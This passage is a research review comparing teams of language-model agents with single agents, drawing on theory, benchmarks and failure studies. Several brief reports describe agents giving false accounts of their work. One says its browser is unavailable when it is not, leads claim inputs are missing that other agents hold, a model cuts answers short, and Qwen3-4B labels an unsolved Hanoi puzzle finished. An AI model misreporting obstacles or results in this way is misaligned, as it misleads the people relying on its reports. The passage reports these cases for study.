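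The method works because each agent can summarize its share of the input without knowing what came before. The same is true of the shuffled cups in the previous section, where an agent that sees only the middle of the sequence can report where a cup in each of the five positions would end up, and the next agent can combine that report with its own.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that these figures are close to the best possible. Every agent has to send at least one message, because flipping any single bit changes the answer. The total work also can't fall below about N steps, provided the transformers use hard attention or fixed precision. Chen and colleagues pointed out that two layers are enough without that restriction, so dividing the work among several agents would save no time.

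Multi-hop questions give the opposite result. Suppose one worker has the fact that George's friend is Mary, another has the fact that Mary's boss is Paula, and the task is to find the boss of George's friend. The manager sends every worker the question "Who is George's friend?", and one returns "Mary". It then sends "Who is Mary's boss?", and another returns "Paula". A single agent with both facts would write the same two names in the same order, so the team saves no dependent steps. It also sends four messages and makes every worker search its facts twice.

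Like Faye in the communication problem, a worker can't determine in advance which fact will matter. It could send all its facts to the manager, but then they would have to fit in one context. The proof that about k messages are necessary covers the worst case, where the facts alternate between two agents. If one agent holds the whole chain, it can answer alone. For multi-hop questions, dividing the input makes room for more facts but doesn't save time.

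### Tests on two Llama models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether real models can follow these protocols, using Meta's open models Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote the protocols by hand, used a program to route messages between agents, and gave each agent a prompt with its role and instructions. The baseline was self-consistency, in which eight copies of the model each read the whole input and voted on the answer. Using 16 copies gave no significant improvement. In most tests, they ran each setting 100 times.

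The recall test used lists of up to 2,048 pairs. The team and the voting copies performed about equally on lists of 64 to 512 pairs, where voting sometimes won, and the team did better on longer lists. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that on short lists, workers whose part doesn't contain the key may invent an answer. A related test hid one sentence about San Francisco in 10,000 to 100,000 words of essays. The voting copies found the sentence every time in 107 of the 121 combinations of length and position, and the team did so in 119.

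The parity strings had 16 to 512 bits, and the prefix-sum team combined results in groups of four. The team consistently beat voting, with the largest lead on long strings. The voting copies lost because they made mistakes. They had room for every step, since their prompt told them to write a running count for the whole string.

A formula from the same work helps to explain this. If each call to the model gives the wrong parity with probability ε, independently of the others, then the final answer after M calls is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2, because two mistakes cancel out. Combining 256 bits in pairs takes 255 calls, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent per call makes the final answer wrong 20 per cent of the time. A single agent that updates its count 256 times with the same error rate does no worse. The team's lead must therefore come from making fewer mistakes per step on short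 strings, not from being able to compute more.

The multi-hop questions had 4 to 20 hops and came with 100, 200 or 500 facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary". Each worker held 20 facts. The team generally beat voting, and its lead grew with the number of hops. At four hops, voting sometimes won. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think that on such short chains the risk of a failed round outweighs the difficulty of finding facts in a longer list.

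The team uses more compute than the baseline. With 500 facts and 20 hops, the team's 25 workers each answer 20 questions, for 500 worker calls, while the baseline makes eight calls. The team also reads about 10,000 facts, against 4,000 for the baseline. A fairer test would let a single agent use as much compute as the team, perhaps by checking each hop before starting the next.

In another test, the models tracked five balls through a series of swaps. According to the prompts, each worker in the prefix-sum version starts from the positions the previous worker left, so the workers can't run at the same time. This version therefore tests the value of a fresh context for every swap rather than that of parallel work.

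As more agents shared the parity task, elapsed time, estimated from the number of tokens written at each level, fell roughly as the theory predicts. When each agent's share was very small, the time rose slightly because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure before answering.

Both Llama models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which choose their own strategy and hide their steps. The tests are good evidence that language models can carry out the protocols, but only weak evidence that a current model working alone would need them.

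Agents left to organise themselves do worse. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the input of 30 algorithmic tasks among agents and grades the tasks by how much communication the best solution needs. It reports that, in 1,620 experiments, the agents chose sensible communication patterns and actively exchanged information but systematically failed to combine what they received. A theorem about the best protocol is therefore a poor guide to how agents will perform when they aren't given that protocol.

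### Prefix sums against voting

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also compared prefix sums with voting in theory. Suppose each voter reads the whole string but can write only about log N tokens, so that voting takes no longer than a prefix sum with N agents. For the vote to give the correct parity every time, the number of voters must then grow at least as fast as 2^(N^c) for some constant c above zero. This holds even if the voters are different models.

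The proof replaces each voter with a circuit of AND and OR gates and adds one majority gate to count the votes. A 1991 theorem shows that any such circuit for parity must be very large. Each voter's circuit is fairly small, so computing parity takes a very large number of voters.

However, the constant c is 1/(4d), where d is the number of layers in the circuit, so it can be very small. With ten layers, N^c for a string of a million bits is only about 1.4, so the theorem gives no useful minimum at realistic lengths. It also covers only voting schemes that never make a mistake, and it depends on the limit on writing, since one agent that may write N tokens can find the parity alone. Still, the result shows that agents who exchange partial results can do some things quickly that independent voters cannot.

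### When the work outgrows one context

Three theoretical papers from 2026 examine the case that the conservation of size sets aside, where the work doesn't fit in a single window.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study the recursive calls from the previous section, in which each subtask gets a fresh context and returns only its answer. Contexts waiting for an answer are stored outside the active window.

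They compare this with other ways of using a window of S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input:

- A chain of thought that keeps everything can solve only problems that an ordinary computer solves in roughly S² steps.
- A model that summarises its work and deletes the rest can solve any problem that needs about S units of memory. No other way of managing a single context does better.
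- A model with unlimited nesting of subtasks can solve any problem that takes up to exponentially many steps in S.

Complexity theorists widely believe that the last of these classes is larger than the second. But if calls can be nested only to a fixed depth, the model can do no more than one that summarises. Many real teams have an orchestrator and a single layer of subagents, which is a nesting depth of one. By this theory, a single agent that manages its context well can solve every kind of problem that such a team can.

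The extra power of deep nesting again comes from storage, since the number of waiting contexts can grow exponentially. The limit on single contexts doesn't apply to an agent that can also read and rewrite a file of unlimited size.

Yang and colleagues also tested the idea on a small scale, training the same 3.18-million-parameter transformer in three ways to search Go positions on a four-by-four board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive version reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5 per cent of the time. A version that erased old work within one context reached 5.6 per cent, and an ordinary chain of thought 1.0 per cent. The comparison is fair because all three used the same network and number of training updates, but the task suits recursion unusually well because every position splits naturally into smaller ones.

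*Transcript-Managed Transformers* (Salishev, 2026) fixes both the number of agents and the amount of text each can see. If the agents can only add text and copy what is visible, the team is a finite-state machine, as a single agent would be, because the visible text of all the agents together has finitely many possible values and determines everything they do next. Finite-state machines can't check whether the brackets match in programs of arbitrary length.

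If the system can delete the newest block of a transcript so that an older block comes back into view, the older text becomes usable memory. With two such transcripts, the system can compute anything a computer can, whether the transcripts belong to one agent or two.

Even when a small window doesn't make a task impossible, it can make it expensive. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how many times a system must call its model when the window is small. For one standard family of computations on n values, the number of calls grows as n²/(C + S) + n, where C is the number of values that fit in the context and S is the number that fit in outside storage. With 10,000 values, room for 100 in the context and no storage, the formula gives about a million calls, because the model has to work out the same results again and again. With storage for another 10,000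 values it gives about 20,000. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

The manager of a team can also fill its context window. If 1,000 workers each send it a 300-token summary, it must read 300,000 tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest merging the summaries in stages, as in a prefix sum. With groups of ten, this takes three rounds, and no agent reads more than 3,000 tokens of summaries at once.

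### What a message carries

The bounds in the table assume that agents send words, and that they choose the right ones. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second assumption matters. In its puzzle, Alice and Bob hold alternate bits of a string, and the bits together determine the probability that "yes" is the right answer. They take turns sending messages. If they send exact probabilities, each message adds one more bit of evidence, and they end up with all the evidence the two of them hold. If they send only the answer they currently prefer, every message repeats the answer Alice's first bit suggested.

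In one example with three bits, Alice's first bit raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to 70 per cent. The second and third bits then lower it by 15 and 10 points, to 45 per cent, so the best answer is "no". But Bob knows only the first two bits, so he gets 55 per cent and says "yes", and Alice learns nothing from his reply. In this three-bit version, they settle on the worse answer a quarter of the time. Probabilities have an advantage partly because an exact number holds more information than a yes or a no.

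Agents can also save time by sending messages earlier. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) proposes passing on each reasoning step as soon as an agent writes it. Three agents working in sequence, each writing 100 steps, normally take the time of 300 steps, but they take the time of about 102 if each starts when the previous agent's first step arrives. This helps only when the early steps are useful on their own. In a multi-hop question, an agent that needs a name from the previous agent still has to wait for it.

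A more radical change is for agents to send each other intermediate results instead of words. As a transformer processes text, it stores these results for every token at each layer in a key-value cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentMAS, a system in which each agent passes its whole cache to the next agent, which places it before its own. Each agent also reasons without writing text, by feeding its last layer's output back in as its next input, and only the final agent produces text.

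Zou and colleagues prove that the next agent then produces the same output as if it had received the previous agent's input and reasoning directly. They also estimate that one of these wordless steps can hold as much information as 236 to 471 tokens of text, depending on model size. This upper estimate rests on an assumption about how models represent ideas.

On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS used 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens than teams that exchange text, and it ran about four times as fast. With the Qwen3-4B model on a set of school science questions, a single agent scored 95.4 per cent using 724 tokens, a text-based team scored 96.4 per cent using 2,420, and LatentMAS scored 98.6 per cent using 581. The token count doesn't include LatentMAS's wordless steps, which also take computation.

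Sending caches reduces the number of tokens but greatly increases the amount of data sent. In a model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers per layer for each token, the cache takes about 147 kilobytes per token, whereas the token takes about two bytes. The extra data matters little if the agents run on the same machine, but a lot if they are far apart. The agents also need matching networks, because the system joins their caches layer by layer.

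Sending a cache could get round the limit on the number of messages for a multi-hop question, because one agent could pass on all its facts at once. The receiving agent would still have to follow the chain, and its context would have to hold both agents' material. When one agent passes on everything it has processed, the team is close to a single agent that continues in the same context under new instructions.

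## What is lost when agents pass messages

An agent that passes on its whole cache loses nothing, but most teams of agents exchange text, which is usually far shorter than what its writer has read. Tran and Kiela base a general argument for single agents on this. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from, so an agent that sees only the message can't be better placed to answer than one that sees the full context. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes an ideal reader that makes full use of everything it is given, and language models don't.

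### The argument from information theory

Let Y be the correct answer, C a single agent's full context, including its reasoning so far, and M the message one agent sends another. The sender writes M from C by some process g, so M = g(C). This process may involve chance, since models usually generate text partly at random.

Information theory measures uncertainty about the answer, H(Y), in bits. Four equally likely answers amount to two bits of uncertainty, and a certain answer amounts to none. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the average number of bits by which reading C reduces this uncertainty. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

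I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

whenever M depends on Y only through C. Processing a text can discard information about the answer but can't add any.

In the earlier question about the king, a worker found that Andersen was born in Denmark in 1805 but reported only "Denmark". If four kings are equally likely given only the country, a reader of that report has two bits of uncertainty and will guess wrong 75 per cent of the time. A reader who also has the date and knows the history has no uncertainty and makes no errors.

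Tran and Kiela prove the same ordering for error rates. They define P_e(C) as the lowest error rate that any method of choosing an answer from C can achieve, and P_e(M) as the lowest for M. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any method that chooses an answer from M.
2. A reader of C can produce M for itself by applying g to C, with the same element of chance.
3. It can then apply the method to M, and it will be right exactly as often as the team.
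4. This imitation is only one of the methods open to a reader of C, and the best of them must do at least as well. Therefore P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

The inequality allows a tie. If the worker reports "Christian VII", the message is much shorter than the context but leaves out nothing that matters. The theorem therefore guarantees that an ideal single agent will do no worse than a team, not that it will do better. The size of any gap depends on what the messages omit.

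The theorem also covers only messages derived from C. If a worker searches the web and reports a fact that isn't in C, its message contains something the single agent lacks, and the inequality no longer applies.

### How much a message loses

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) extend the argument from answers to decisions. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, they model a team as a network of agents that pass messages forward until one of them acts. They prove that without new signals from outside, no such network can beat a central decision maker that sees all the same evidence and makes the best use of it. This holds no matter how serious each kind of mistake is, because the central decision maker could always imitate the network.

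A message can lose useful information without raising the error rate. Suppose an agent's notes on a yes-or-no question make "yes" 90 per cent likely half the time and 60 per cent likely the other half, but the agent reports "probably yes" either way. From that report, the next agent can only conclude that "yes" is 75 per cent likely. Both agents would always answer "yes", so both would be wrong 25 per cent of the time. But if the team should act only when it is at least 80 per cent sure of "yes", the first agent would act in half the cases and the second would never act.

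Ao and colleagues therefore measure the loss in the probabilities themselves. They compare the probabilities an ideal reader would assign after seeing all the evidence with those it would assign after seeing only the message, and average the difference over all cases. Under the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, the loss is the average squared difference. In the example, the message moves each probability by 0.15, so the loss is 0.0225. Under a logarithmic score, the loss is I(Y;C|M), the information about the answer that the context adds to the message, which is about 0.09 bits in the example.

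In the first version's tests with language models, later agents in a chain never saw the original question. These conditions are harsher than those in a team where every agent is given the question.

The November 2026 version of the paper examines what a short message should contain, and proves that messages of equal length and accuracy can differ greatly in value. A scheduling problem illustrates one of its theorems. Two people are each free in just one of 100 slots, spread over ten days with ten hours each. Each has an assistant who can send an organiser one of ten possible messages, and the organiser can then ask either assistant about particular slots. If both assistants report the day and the days match, ten slots remain possible, and the organiser may need ten questions to find out whether the two people can meet. If one reports the day and the other the hour, only one slot could suit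 both people, and two questions are always enough. However, if both report the day and the days differ, the organiser knows at once that no meeting is possible.

A message can also be good for the next step and bad for later ones. Suppose an inspector can send ten bits, enough to report which of ten machines are available or which of 1,024 places holds the only spare. If people ask for the spare less often than for any one machine, reporting on the machines gives the most correct answers without further checking. But anyone who needs the spare may have to check 1,023 places. If the inspector reports where the spare is instead, no request takes more than one check. An agent writing a summary should therefore consider how hard each fact would be to find again, as well as how likely the next agent is to need it.

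### What a new signal adds

Ao and colleagues also tested what a reviewer can contribute. Language agents had to assign service appointments to providers, using short reports from specialists who had each read one record. A planner assigned five of eight cases correctly. A reviewer that saw the same reports also got five right. Another reviewer, which could request the complete records, got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case.

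Eight cases are too few to estimate a success rate. But Ao and colleagues also calculated the best possible decision for each set of reports and found that the planner and the first reviewer had always made it. The remaining mistakes came from facts missing from the reports.

When an agent has reasoned badly, a second look at the same text can still help. New evidence, such as a database record, the result of running a program or a human reviewer's own knowledge, can also correct mistakes that careful reasoning can't. Ao and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a central decision maker that lacks this evidence. If the decision maker receives it, the theorem applies again, so the benefit comes from the evidence and doesn't depend on having a second agent.

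### Information that a model cannot use

The best possible error rate is defined for a reader who can do any calculation, however long. Factoring shows why this assumption matters. Anyone who has the number 8,051 can in principle work out that it is 83 × 97, so the factors contain no new information. But having them makes many questions easier, such as whether 97 divides the number or what its factors add up to. If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, multiplying them takes a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover them from the product in a practical time on ordinary computers.

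Yilun Xu and colleagues defined this idea precisely in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start with a limited set of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The usable information that a text holds about an answer is how much the text reduces the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the set can achieve when predicting the answer. If the set includes every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. With a limited set, processing the text can increase its usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

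Suppose a predictor must determine whether the smaller factor of a 600-digit number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If the number ends in 1, the last digits of its two factors are 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9, so all four answers remain about equally likely. A predictor that can't factor the number gets almost none of the two bits it needs, but it gets both if it receives the factors.

A worker's message can therefore help the next agent even when it contains only conclusions drawn from text that the next agent could have read. But this alone doesn't favour a team, because a single agent can write the same conclusions in its chain of thought and read them back. Tran and Kiela include this earlier reasoning in C. A second agent helps here only if it can do a calculation that the first can't do reliably, perhaps because it is a different model or works from a shorter text.

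Tran and Kiela note that their guarantee holds only if the agent uses its context perfectly. They represent imperfect use by replacing the context, C, with a degraded version in which some of the text is missing, altered or buried among distractions. More degradation can never lower the best possible error rate. Under the theorem, the message still can't allow a lower error rate than the full context, but it could allow a lower one than the degraded version. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that a single agent's advantage will shrink as it uses its context less well, and that a well-designed team may sometimes overtake it.

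Their mathematics also limits how a team can do this. If an agent reads a long context badly and then summarises it, the summary is based on the degraded text, so the inequality applies again with that text in place of C. An ideal reader of the summary could do no better than an ideal reader of the degraded text. To recover what was lost, some agent has to read the original better, for example after the team has divided it into short pieces. A summary can still help a real model by making the remaining information easier to use.

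### Evidence divided among four agents

Some teams never have all the evidence in one place. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents chose between two options in cases such as hiring, investment and buying property. The evidence all four agents shared supported the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that, combined with the rest, showed the other option to be better. The agents discussed the case and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 cases for each model and counted how often a majority chose the better option.

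For most of the Claude models tested, a majority of the four agents voted for the better option in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases. Four agents tossing coins would do so 31 per cent of the time, since a two-two split doesn't count. When a single agent had all the facts, its success rate was close to 100 per cent. The models could therefore judge the evidence once they had it, but as a group they failed to share it and act on it. In principle, each agent could have listed all its facts for the others, which would have given every voter nearly the same context as the single agent.

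The exception was Mythos 5, whose groups succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. Their evidence was divided in the same way, so the division alone did not make the other groups' large losses unavoidable. But even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than one agent with all the facts.

Anthropic compares these results with research on human groups, which tend to keep discussing what everyone already knows. Members may never mention facts that only they have, or may stop pressing them once the others seem to agree. An agent has to recognise that its own information is decisive, and the others have to give that one agent more weight than an apparent consensus.

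The experiment is good evidence that discussion can fail to bring the relevant facts together, but it doesn't measure how much using a team usually hurts performance. Anthropic designed the cases so that the common evidence was misleading. In many real tasks, that evidence would support the right answer, or the designer could put everything into one context. Tran and Kiela's experiments on ordinary multi-hop questions are a better guide to those tasks.

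Telling agents to trust one another more would be risky, because an agent that accepted every claim would do better when a colleague has a decisive fact but worse when a colleague is lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned that any source might be unreliable and could catch the liar only by noticing contradictions between the scouts' overlapping reports. As the lying increased, Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

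### How teams fail in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of team failures. Expert annotators studied 150 traces, which are complete records of what the agents in a team wrote and did, and identified 14 failure modes. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to apply the labels to more than 1,600 traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks.

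The table gives each failure mode's share of all the failures they labelled.

| Category | Failure mode | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| System design | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5 |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7 |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4 |
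| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| Between agents | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| Between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4 |
| Between agents | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| Between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2 |
| Checking | Stopping too early | 6.2 |
| Checking | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
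| Checking | Checking incorrectly | 9.1 |

System design accounts for about 44 per cent of the failures, problems between agents for 32 per cent and checking for 24 per cent. Many of these failures could also happen to a single agent, including the most common problem in the between-agents category, acting against one's own stated reasoning. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which are closest to the loss in Tran and Kiela's theorem, together make up less than 3 per cent of the failures.

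That figure may be too low, because a reader of a trace will notice a repeated step more easily than a fact that no agent mentioned. The catalogue also covers only teams, so it can't show whether single agents would have failed less often on the same tasks.

Labels from language models also need some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that different models labelled the causes of failure differently even when given the same material and definitions. Finding where a failure began is even harder. In one setting tested in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), automatic methods identified the responsible agent in 52 to 69 per cent of cases, but the decisive step in only 23 to 38 per cent.

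An error can be common without ruining the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' labels to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones, so repetition may often be a harmless part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checking appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs but only 14 per cent of successful ones. This gap was also large for Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

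Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, made a similar comparison for agents that discuss a question over several rounds. They studied 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. About 91 per cent of the successful discussions contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35 per cent. The agents failed to correct errors in 94 per cent of the failed discussions and 37 per cent of the successful ones. They stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60 per cent of the failed discussions and 8 per cent of the successful ones.

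This contrast is partly built into the comparison, because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer must have left some error uncorrected. Pitre and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding the outcome when labelling errors for the comparison, but a label such as "persistent" still depends on how the discussion ends.

Their comparisons of designs on the same questions are stronger evidence. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-hop questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, whereas increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. This fits Ao and colleagues' distinction between new signals and further processing of old ones. Pitre and colleagues also found that in 13.5 per cent of all cases, a minority of agents started with the correct answer but failed to change the group's answer, while in 5.8 per cent such a minority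 succeeded. This is similar to what happened in Anthropic's hidden profiles. Most of the models in these discussions were small or old by current standards.

More recent models have some of the same problems. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations, and each held documents or permissions that the others lacked. No single agent could therefore be given all the evidence, as when two law firms can't show each other privileged files.

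Whether the lead agent contacted the others depended mainly on how the task was worded. If the instructions named documents another agent held, the lead usually asked for them. Otherwise, it often asked nobody, even though it had a directory of the other agents. In one antitrust case, the lead said that an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet had not been provided, although agents it had never contacted held both. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

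Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. In one run, an agent reported that it couldn't reach the web because its browser tool was switched off, but it could have fetched the page with a short script. False reports like this led whole teams to stop trying.

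## How errors build up in one long context

An agent that keeps all its work in one context loses no information in handoffs. But its mistakes stay in the context too, and later steps build on them. The damage depends on whether the agent makes more errors as its context grows and on how many of them it catches.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and one wrong step spoils the result. It then completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. Its chance of success falls to 50 per cent when n is about ln 0.5 / ln p. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time reaches that point after 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time reaches it after 693.

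This argument is usually a warning, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to make an optimistic point. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the score on a single-step test, yet it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

As in the parity test, splitting the steps among agents doesn't help by itself. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is 37 per cent, whether one agent does them all or ten agents share them.

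The formula assumes a constant error rate. In their imaginary ledger, Anchan and Sen suppose instead that the rate rises with the length of the context, from about 1 per cent on the first transaction to 5 per cent on the 22nd and 19 per cent on the 100th. An agent would get all 100 transactions right about 41 per cent of the time if the rate stayed at its starting value, but only about twice in 100,000 attempts if it rose this way. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how strongly accuracy over a long task depends on how the error rate changes as the context grows.

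The formula also applies the same error rate to every run. If a model makes no errors in half its runs, perhaps because it has found a sound method, and gets 2 per cent of steps wrong in the other half, its average accuracy is still 99 per cent per step. But it completes 693 steps without error about half the time, whereas the formula gives a success rate below 0.1 per cent.

Above all, the formula leaves out error correction. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proved a version of the argument that allows for some recovery. Let s_n be the probability that the result is right after n steps, and ε the chance that a step turns a right result into a wrong one. Let c be the highest chance that a step turns a wrong result back into a right one. Then

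s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_{n−1} + c(1 − s_{n−1})

The first term covers right results that stay right, and the second covers wrong results that are later corrected. As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε), so the error rate is certain to approach one only if c is negligible compared with ε.

Dziri and colleagues think that c is usually negligible, because they are thinking of a wrong input that happens to lead to the right output. But a model that rereads its work and repairs a mistake has also recovered. If it goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps and has a 10 per cent chance of repairing a standing error at each step, its result is right about 91 per cent of the time, however long the chain. Without repairs, its chance of completing 500 steps correctly is 0.7 per cent. Repair helps only with mistakes that an agent can undo, such as a miscalculated balance, and not with an email it has already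 sent.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

Dziri and colleagues drew problems as computation graphs to study how models fail as a problem gets more complex. Each point is a value, and each arrow shows that one value is used to calculate another. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 to get 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations, which here is four: multiply, carry, add and join.

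"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about which person lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT 55 per cent. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest.

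Extra training didn't solve this. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, and it became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on fully worked steps. They also kept training long after the scores had stopped improving, at a cost of $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for worked steps, but results on larger problems didn't improve.

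Dziri and colleagues also used the graphs to separate local errors, which are wrong calculations on correct inputs, from propagation errors, which are correct calculations on wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, as the compounding argument predicts. But the written steps didn't always determine the answer. When the trained GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, an unfamiliar size of problem, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. The researchers concluded that the models largely matched patterns from their training data.

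This is good evidence about those three models but weak support for the suggestion in *Faith and Fate* that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. None of the three had learned to reason at length before answering. By 2025, GPT-5 could look up and add more than 2,000 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test. That task is different, but it requires a much longer chain of simple operations than any of these multiplications.

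### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied the same question in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

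The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens, but the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model scored zero or close to it. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

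The compounding formula explains part of this collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles. If it used the minimum number of moves and its errors were independent, it got 99.3 per cent of moves right. At that accuracy, it should solve 43 per cent of seven-disk puzzles, 3 per cent of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1 per cent of ten-disk puzzles. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, a constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability.

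But a constant error rate can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceeded output limits. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Most models failed before nine disks, well short of that limit, so he suggested that the models had cut their answers short. In one replication, a model stopped and gave its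 reason as "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Models still began to fail the river puzzle at three pairs, so the main result held. On the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, which meant that a shortage of space wasn't the cause. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random token choice didn't cause the failures either.

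Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Several wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Together, the results show that the models could write the method as a program but couldn't reliably carry out the steps themselves, which a single agent doesn't need to do if it can run code.

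Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out limits on output, they requested only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the current position. The model still struggled from about eight disks. They then had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory, and this team began to struggle at just four disks. It rarely broke the rules, but it often moved disks back and forth without ever finishing. With ten trials per size, this is a small experiment, but it is a clear case of a second agent making things worse. (A different system, which gives every move to a fresh agent and takes votes, completed a Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without an error.)

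On the river puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which can take 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when some steps require much more thought than others.

*BeyondBench* (2025) records an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves instead of correcting the error, and labeled the puzzle finished at move 63.

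These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can do. Researchers still use the puzzles to study how errors arise. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Hanoi and checkers puzzles and has it write out the position after every move, so researchers can tell whether it chose a wrong move or recorded the position incorrectly.

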